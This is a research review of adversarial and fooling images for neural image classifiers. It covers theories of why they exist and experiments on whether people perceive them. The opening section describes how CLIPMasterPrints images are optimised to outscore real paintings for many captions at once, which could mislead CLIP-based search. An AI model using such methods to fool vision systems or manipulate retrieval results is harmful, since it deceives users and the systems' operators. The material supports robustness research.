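A fooling image can get high confidence from an ordinary classifier for only one class, because the confidences add up to 1. CLIP scores an image against a caption by the cosine similarity between their embeddings, so one image can score highly for many captions at once.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such pictures by minimising the loss

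L(x) = −min{s(x, c₁), …, s(x, cₙ)}

where s(x, c) is the score for caption c. Each step therefore improves the caption that currently fits worst. An average would allow the search to do very well on a few captions and neglect the rest.

They used three search methods. The first was gradient descent from a random image. The second was projected gradient descent from an existing picture, with changes limited to 15 grey levels per value, which keeps the original recognisable. The third needed no gradients. It evolved the 7,056 numbers that an image generator's decoder turns into a picture, using about 560,000 evaluations.

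CLIP gave ten famous paintings scores of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, and random noise scored below 0.2. The single image from gradient descent scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, the altered picture 0.45 to 0.49, and the evolved image 0.32 to 0.38. A search engine using CLIP would therefore rank the gradient descent image and the altered picture above the real painting for every title. The evolved image had a smaller lead, and for *Las Meninas* its score and the painting's both round to 0.33.

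Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet classes with one image. The image from gradient descent scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs of those classes (99.92%). It also scored higher than 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, although the search had never used those classes' names. They attribute this to related meanings among the names. When they targeted half of the terms for kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle or musical instrument, the image usually scored nearly as well on the other half.

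They trace the weakness to the modality gap, a systematic separation between CLIP's picture and caption embeddings. Even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3, so an unnatural image can lie closer to many captions than any real photograph does. To test this, they shifted the two groups of embeddings towards each other. The table shows the share of photographs in the 25 target classes that scored lower than the fooling image.

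| Search | Original model | Same image, shifted model | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| Projected gradient descent from a picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolution without gradients | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift made existing images almost useless, but an attacker who knows about it can still make images that beat well over a third of the photographs. The modality gap therefore explains much, but not all, of the weakness. Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect the altered images, which was right 99.01% of the time. They tested it only on images made by the same method as its training images, so its accuracy on images from a different search is unknown.

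## Later explanations of why these images exist

A steep response to small input changes explains how a tiny perturbation can alter a label, but not why training makes networks so sensitive or why separately trained networks share some of the same weak directions. Since 2016, researchers have looked for the cause in the position of the decision boundary, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training images and how networks store features.

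### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin began with a counterexample to the claim that linear behaviour is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and equal on the right, so the most efficient way to change its classification was to turn the right half from black to white, which would change a person's classification too. The classifier therefore had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 inputs.

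Their own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Suppose a picture has only two values. The first, x₁, is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second, x₂, always stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the score x₁ is always right, and a picture has to move a distance of 1 to reach its boundary. A classifier that uses x₁ + 100x₂ is also right on every real picture, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size, but changing x₂ by about 0.01 is enough to reach its boundary. This boundary is tilted about 89 degrees from the first, and testing on real pictures would not reveal the tilt.

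Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average pictures of the two classes. They calculate that a large tilt can have little effect on ordinary accuracy. If the data are normally distributed and the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of pictures.

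A classifier might tilt its boundary to fit unusual training pictures. To test this, 5% of the half-black and half-white pictures were replaced with pure noise. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the boundary tilted by about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise picture, the tilt rose to 87 degrees, and barely visible, fine-grained perturbations could fool the classifier. On handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at a tilt between those two values.

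They hypothesised that deep networks overfit in a similar, non-linear way, and that suitable regularisation might therefore protect them. One of their results weakens this hypothesis. After they rescaled each pixel by a standard method, the classifier with the best regularisation got only 1.2% of the test digits wrong, although its angle was about 86 degrees. Severe tilting can therefore occur in a classifier that generalises well. They also say they don't know how to regularise deep networks effectively.

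*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to adversarial training and conjectures that this training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. The input gradient would then point along directions in which real pictures vary, and adversarial examples would look more like real pictures.

### Random noise and the worst direction

A tilted boundary can be very close to a picture without random noise crossing it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated that if the boundary is flat, random noise has to be about √n times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, because so little of the noise points towards the boundary. Here n is the number of pixel values, so the factor is about 388 for a photograph.

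They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times the minimum length, where n is the total number of dimensions. When m is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so a mostly random perturbation can still be very effective.

The theorem also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough relative to the distance. Fawzi and colleagues tested its prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each. For subspaces from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, the average perturbation was within 10% of the predicted length. They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding an invisible mixture of these words to a photograph made a network label it "pineapple".

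The averages don't include noise in a single random direction, the case for which the theorem requires the flattest boundary. The evidence for flatness comes from two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, since curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions. The theorem explains why noise does little harm to a picture near the boundary, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is so near, because it takes that distance as given.

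### A small error rate on a sphere

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tried to derive that distance from the error rate. They replaced pictures with random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell the spheres apart.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then classified 20 million new points without a mistake. The researchers then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent along the surface of the sphere, so every altered point still belonged to its class. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

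The original form of boundary tilting can't explain these errors, because they lie on the sphere itself rather than just outside the data, and points on a sphere vary equally in every direction.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this dataset. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

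Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For an accuracy of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.10.

The proof relies on the fact that the error region furthest from the other points, on average, is a round cap at one pole. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface must begin only about 0.10 above the equator. Most points are then about that far from an error. Shrinking the cap increases this distance very slowly. To double the distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

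Across 60 networks, covering three architectures and five amounts of training data, the measured distances were always close to the limit. On this dataset, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One of the architectures squares its hidden activations, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, this network learned a perfect boundary. With a million training points, it classified all 20 million test points correctly, but its ellipsoid was wrong along at least 325 of the 500 axes. Errors in different directions cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can exploit them separately. When the researchers started training from a perfect boundary, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

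*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough to build a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the two spheres. Its method relies on the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. The task is therefore possible despite the geometry, although it is very hard for standard networks to learn.

The limit is harder to apply to real pictures, which aren't spread evenly over a sphere. If MNIST digits were, a network with 1% error would have its nearest errors at about 8% of a digit's length. DeepFool's perturbations for LeNet averaged 20%. DeepFool's perturbations are about 1.6 times longer than necessary on MNIST, but correcting for this still gives a distance of about 12%. This rough comparison suggests that real digits allow more robustness than the sphere model does. *From Approximation to Emergence*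 (2026) likewise treats the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for more general data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises the argument. If a class occupies less than half of the input space, most of its points lie close to its edge in high dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the probability that an image is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within a fixed distance approaches 1.

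The theorem requires the probability density of the images to stay below a fixed limit, which may not be true of photographs. For example, images enlarged by copying pixels all lie on a flat surface with no volume, so their density has no such limit and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Theorems for random convolutional networks

Other theorems make weaker assumptions about the images but assume that the network's weights are random. The earlier ones covered fully connected networks, and two recent papers extend them to convolutional networks.

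*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) treats an image as a grid of positions, each with k values, or channels. The first theorem covers networks with a random convolutional first layer and any further layers, of any width or depth, provided that all activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The second covers random convolutional ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and any width above a small minimum. In both cases, an input x almost certainly has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√k, or less for typical inputs.

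The proof for odd activations applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. Random weights favour no direction, so x is no different from any of its rotated versions. Reversing the sign of x reverses the network's answer, so each label belongs to half of these versions. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of the rotations is close to almost all the others, so x very probably has a close neighbour with the other label. Daniely proves that this neighbour exists but gives no method for finding it.

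*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* gives such a method. For a typical input with n values, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√n changes the label with at least 95% probability. No general result could guarantee a much shorter distance, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of this size. The theorem covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers, whose width doesn't grow too much from one to the next. Their activation functions must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it.

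This distance can be compared with measurements on trained networks, although the theorem leaves its constant unspecified. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the ratio 1/√n is 0.26%, and DeepFool's average perturbations were 0.19% to 0.27% of the picture's length. These figures are close, so trained ImageNet networks may be about as fragile as random ones. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the ratio is 1.8% and the average perturbations were 2.3% to 3.0%. For MNIST digits, the ratio is 3.6% and the average perturbations were 11% to 20%, or three to six times as large.

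The results in both papers also require many channels. In the ReLU theorem and the 2026 theorem, the number of channels must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, and Daniely's distance is short only if k is large. An ordinary colour picture has three channels, so the theorems don't directly describe the input layer of a standard image classifier.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

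*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns that really predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The earlier accounts treat these examples as mistakes.

They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is high. Its usefulness under attack is

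the average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ]

where δ is the perturbation. Suppose that a faint texture has an average strength of 0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures. It helps a classifier tell cats from dogs, but a change of 0.02 makes a dog's texture look like a cat's. Such a feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards the network for using it, because the loss depends only on whether a pattern helps and not on whether a person can see it.

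Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a random target label, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network only on pictures made in this way, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

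To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. The visible dog gives no information about the label, because the target was chosen at random. Yet the second network classified 88% of unaltered test pictures correctly, according to the figure quoted in *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019). If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

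Goh objects that a perturbation towards "cat" may also add faint traces of the features that people use, such as the shape of an ear. The second network could learn from these traces instead. Goh found that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points, which leaves at most 64.5 points for non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that result from aberrations in a classifier and don't reflect any pattern in the data. The experiment with apparently mislabelled pictures still shows that some perturbations contain useful information, but Nakkiran's examples show that others need not, so the predictive-features account can't explain every adversarial example.

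Other replies examined the features themselves. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for concrete cases. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) responded in *Discussion and Author Responses*, crediting the commenters with refining their understanding, partly by visualising such features.

Ilyas and colleagues also made one dataset with only non-robust features, which was enough to train an accurate classifier, and another with only robust features, which gave good robustness after ordinary training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter definition of usefulness, under which a feature must also help in other training paradigms, not just when a network learns to classify labelled pictures. It concludes that non-robust features don't meet this definition. However, a feature can influence a classifier without helping with other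 tasks.

The account also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same predictive patterns, even if they have different architectures or see different halves of a dataset, so a perturbation that adds one of these patterns can fool several networks. However, Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, so the networks can't all rely on the same patterns to the same degree.

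### More features than dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store more than 20 features if the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It works well if most features are absent from any one picture, because few of them then interfere with each other.

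If features i and j have directions fᵢ and fⱼ, activating i by an amount aᵢ also appears to activate j by aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ). The network can suppress small amounts of this interference with a negative constant, but an attacker can activate many features at once. For example, if 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, each contributes 0.01 and together they contribute 1. This is the linear argument about many small changes, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. The attacker can do this at each layer.

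Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per hidden unit. (The published formula divides by n, which the same section uses for the 100 input features, but the result can exceed 1 only if the divisor is the 20 hidden units.) A simple attack could change the input by 10% of its average length.

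In the first experiment, Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the 30 models stored more of them per unit and were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with rarer features look less vulnerable.

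The second experiment changed the models' robustness and measured the effect on superposition. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs made the models more robust, and superposition fell. Features in the ordinary models interfered with each other about twice as much as those in the robust ones. In toy models, then, superposition and robustness each change when the other is changed. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the amount alone doesn't determine vulnerability.

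Gorton and Lewis tested how robustness affects superposition in a real image classifier, but they couldn't test the reverse because nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a network such as ResNet18. They compared ImageNet ResNet18s trained against attacks of different sizes. Nobody has a method for measuring superposition directly in such networks either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. With the same number of active features, the reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

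This result suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that superposition makes ordinary ResNet18s vulnerable. Reduced superposition may not be the reason for the better reconstruction either, though Gorton and Lewis can think of no other explanation. A network that learns to ignore faint patterns may have simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

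They also counted the active features in adversarial pictures. In ResNet18's last stage, the average rose from 126 on ordinary pictures to 351 after a projected-gradient attack, but only to 128 after a single gradient-sign step. The first increase fits the theory well. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might use more features for any unusual picture, so the increase isn't direct evidence of interference.

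If this account is right, a more robust network has less superposition and so stores fewer features. This would help explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, and why Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks learned nothing useful under adversarial training.

### Class regions that fill pixel space

Most of these accounts concern altered photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) connect these photographs with fooling images. They study each class's perceptual manifold, their term for the set of all pictures that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence.

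They sample this set by running gradient ascent from uniform random noise and stopping as soon as the confidence passes 90%. With an ordinary network, each sample still looks like noise, so it is a fooling image.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λₙ along the samples' main perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

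If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. The other estimate compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. This estimate is too low when there are too few samples.

The table compares the confident images of ordinary networks with natural pictures of a class.

| Network and picture size | Measure | Network's confident images | Natural pictures |
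|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | Participation ratio | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full size (150,528 values) | Participation ratio | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as 3,060 dimensions compared with about 20. Those figures come from different measures, but the gap is large on either one. For CLIP, which has no fixed classes, they required a similarity of 0.6 to a caption, twice the usual value for a natural picture. A caption of random letters gave about the same number of dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom".

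Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. Almost any picture is then close to an image that the network assigns to another class. Changing a photograph into that image produces an adversarial example, and changing noise into it produces a fooling image.

They illustrate the effect of dimension on distance with an ellipsoid of d dimensions at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

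(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term is the distance in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by an average squared amount of 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains along the ellipsoid's own directions if the point lies beyond its edge.

For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all D dimensions. The squared distance between two random points is 512. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, or 33 grey levels per pixel value, which is far more than an adversarial perturbation needs. The ellipsoid therefore shows that distance falls as dimensions are added, but it doesn't explain how small adversarial perturbations are.

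To test the idea, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The sets of images that the more robust networks classified confidently had fewer dimensions. For the most robust network, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above the 10 of natural pictures. The average squared distance from noise to a confidently classified image was close to zero for the networks whose sets had the most dimensions and about 600 for those whose sets had the fewest. Distances from natural pictures followed the same pattern, and ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

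This evidence is correlational, because nobody reduced the dimension directly and measured whether robustness improved. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, including the size of its input gradient, and any of these could affect both dimension and robustness.

The method may also produce part of the correlation. Robust networks are generally less confident, at about 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a much rarer set of images for them than for ordinary networks. Also, every search starts from noise that varies equally in all directions. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples keep almost all of that variation, and the participation ratio is necessarily high. The value of 3,060 therefore largely reflects an important fact about the network, that confident images lie very close to random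 noise. The distance and the dimension aren't independent measurements of that fact.

### Which accounts are compatible?

The predictive-features account fits well with boundary tilting. If a faint pattern helps predict the label, a network that uses it must give it a large weight, which tilts the boundary along a direction in which pictures vary little. The accounts differ on why the boundary tilts. Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting, but a pattern that only fits quirks of the training pictures shouldn't help a new network classify unaltered test pictures. Networks trained on apparently mislabelled pictures could classify such test pictures, which favours predictive patterns as the explanation, at least for the part of the accuracy that the leakage Goh described can't explain.

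Superposition is compatible with both explanations. It describes how a network might store predictive features, and interference between those features is one way a small perturbation can have a large effect. Gorton and Lewis explain the same training experiment by suggesting that a perturbation activates combinations of useful features that interfere with the target. That would make the perturbation partly a bug and partly a feature. To determine how much each contributes, researchers would need a way to change superposition in a real network without changing what the network learns.

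The geometric results are most useful as background to the other accounts. Random noise and a perturbation in the worst direction differ in their effects whenever the boundary is close and nearly flat, regardless of why the boundary is there. The stronger claim, that a large number of input values makes adversarial examples unavoidable, fits the evidence less well. All 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared take the same 3,072 input values, yet their robust accuracy differs by more than 70 percentage points.

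Salvatore and colleagues object that the whole set of images a robust network accepts has fewer dimensions, so the network does more than ignore certain features. But a network that ignored many faint patterns would need larger changes to become confident, which could also give the set fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues' account is also compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of fooling images, since a discriminative model that is confident far from its training pictures can have confident regions that extend through most of pixel space.

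## What people see in adversarial and fooling images

The predictive-features account assumes that networks use patterns people don't notice. The definitions of adversarial and fooling images also assume that people can't see adversarial perturbations and can't recognise fooling images. The papers of 2013 and 2014 supported these two assumptions mainly with pictures that readers could judge for themselves. Experiments with participants have since found exceptions to both.

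### Noticing the change

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested perturbations of 1 to 8 grey levels per value. Participants almost always missed the smallest ones but noticed larger ones fairly often.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise designed to disrupt image generators rather than classifiers. Volunteers compared each original face photograph with an altered version and tried to identify the altered one. They succeeded 35% of the time when the noise was limited to 4 grey levels, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16. Guessing should give 50%, so the 35% is hard to interpret, but the noise was plainly visible at 16 levels.

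Visibility also depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people who were looking for perturbations flagged 42% of altered pictures at 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8. In a second test at 16 levels, participants saw 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks. They believed that half were unaltered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half of the pictures, the four rates must average about 50%. They therefore show which attacks were easier to see, but not how often people would notice each one.

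A perturbation within the usual limit can change what people think a picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks with a limit of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After the attacks, people overwhelmingly labelled a picture of a house "road", as the network did, and consistently saw a picture of the sea as a mountain. Such cases count as the network's mistakes when robust accuracy is measured, although people make them too.

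### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can tell which label a network gave to a misleading image. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They recruited 200 people online for each of seven experiments and 400 for the remaining one.

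Five experiments used images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. In one, participants labelled the images themselves instead of guessing the machine's answer. In another, they saw eight images of static at once and picked the one that best matched a label. The remaining experiments used digits altered by the saliency-map method, photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

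The table gives the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, as Zhou and Firestone reported it. It also gives the average agreement, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
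| 48 CPPN images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 48 CPPN images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 CPPN images | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 CPPN images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 images of static | Image that best fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | Nine digits, without the original | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
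| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 textured objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When participants chose from 48 labels, about 90% beat chance, but on average they matched the network on only one image in ten. Chance is one match in 48, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network by this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

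Zhou and Firestone chose their measure because attention and motivation affect raw scores. Results on this measure are good evidence that the agreement isn't due to chance, but they don't show how strong it is. With 48 labels, average agreement was about five times the guessing rate but still low.

Agreement also varied greatly between images, and was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. A few images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like their class and so hardly qualify as unrecognisable. Many others share only a colour or shape with their class. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was on average their ninth or tenth most popular choice.

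### The effect of the alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels. For example, one image that the network labels "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve. Few randomly chosen objects would fit that curve, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp all could.

They tested this with ten of the CPPN images and four labels per image. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people chose between the network's label and three labels for objects that shared visible features with the image. This group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

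Someone who can rule out two of the three wrong labels and then guesses between the remaining two labels will match the network half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for someone who can't rule out any. Participants could therefore reach about 50% agreement with the network without recognising a volcano in the image. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

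The harder test isn't neutral either, because the researchers picked confusing alternatives by eye. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the task harder by offering the network's top two labels, and people still preferred the first in 61.6% of cases. But when a network assigns more than 99% confidence to one label, its second-ranked label may not be the alternative that people find most tempting. Agreement rates depend on both the image and the labels offered, so neither 74% nor 28.5% measures how recognisable the images are in themselves.

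How often people agree with the network also depends on which images they see. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. When other participants chose between the network's label and random alternatives, they agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical images and significantly below chance on the least typical, although the network was equally confident in both.

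People did no better than chance on static images evolved to fool an MNIST network. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images that fooled AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three images matched a class. Agreement with the networks was at chance overall, and not significantly above chance for any single image. In Zhou and Firestone's study, by contrast, agreement was above chance for all eight static images, but Zhou and Firestone had noticed that those images often contain a small object-like shape near the centre.

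Images that fooled many networks were no easier for people to label. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels shared features with the image, people agreed with the networks less often than chance. They agreed more with one another, so they were responding to something in the images, but not to what determined the networks' label.

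Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud without thinking that the cloud is a dog. An ordinary classifier cannot distinguish between looking like a dog and being one, because it must always choose a label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also raises the question of whether people would use such features to categorise things even if they could recognise them.

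### Briefly shown pictures

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations that were more likely to affect people. They gave each of ten ImageNet networks an extra layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, attacked all ten at once, and kept only the perturbations that fooled all of them. The perturbations were limited to 32 grey levels, which is large enough to notice on a screen.

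The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a series of noise patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The brief exposure caused some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made a small effect easier to detect. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation added the same amount of noise but had almost no effect on networks.

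People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give effect sizes for what appear to be the same data. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in error rate over the control condition was 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d was 0.66, meaning a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

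A higher error rate alone doesn't show that people saw the class the attacker had chosen, because the perturbation might have hidden an important part of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures that belonged to neither class. For example, they perturbed an airplane towards "dog" and asked people whether it was a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the targeted one significantly more than half of the time. The perturbation had influenced their choice, but neither answer was correct, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that the perturbation caused a mistake.

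People usually label the altered pictures correctly when they have unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test this way, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped control (Cohen's d = 0.45). They accept that the perturbation may cause part of this effect by covering useful details.

Elsayed and colleagues also object to making invisibility part of the definition, because an adversarial example that had to leave human perception unchanged could never fool a person. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original picture, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class.

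### Small changes and unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and let participants look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because the original object was the same in both, it couldn't determine the answer. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants:

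- In the first, one version made networks more confident in the correct class and the other made them less confident. Participants chose, for example, the more cat-like of two cats.
- In the next, one version had a perturbation towards a wrong class and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- In the last, the two perturbations aimed at different wrong classes, and the question alternated between them.

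On average, people chose the version networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was statistically reliable even at 2 grey levels, with a Cohen's d of 0.18 to 0.20.

In the last experiment, people chose the targeted version on 52% of trials at 2 grey levels, whereas a network that hadn't been part of the attack did so on 85.3%. If people had followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, 52% would mean they followed it on 4% of trials. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

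This experiment is the best evidence that the bias has a particular direction, because people's answers about the same pair of pictures differed systematically with the question. Sharpness or general distortion couldn't produce that result. The question is strange, though, since people might have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

People made few errors labelling single altered pictures, even at 16 grey levels. A small perturbation can therefore influence which of two nearly identical pictures a person picks when forced to choose, without changing what they think either one shows.

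Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a self-attention network, the type that includes vision transformers. Participants more often chose the self-attention version as the better match for the target class, with a Cohen's d of 0.91. The self-attention perturbations follow object edges more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. People can therefore see some of the patterns that networks use, but they give them much less weight.

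### Large changes that keep the correct label

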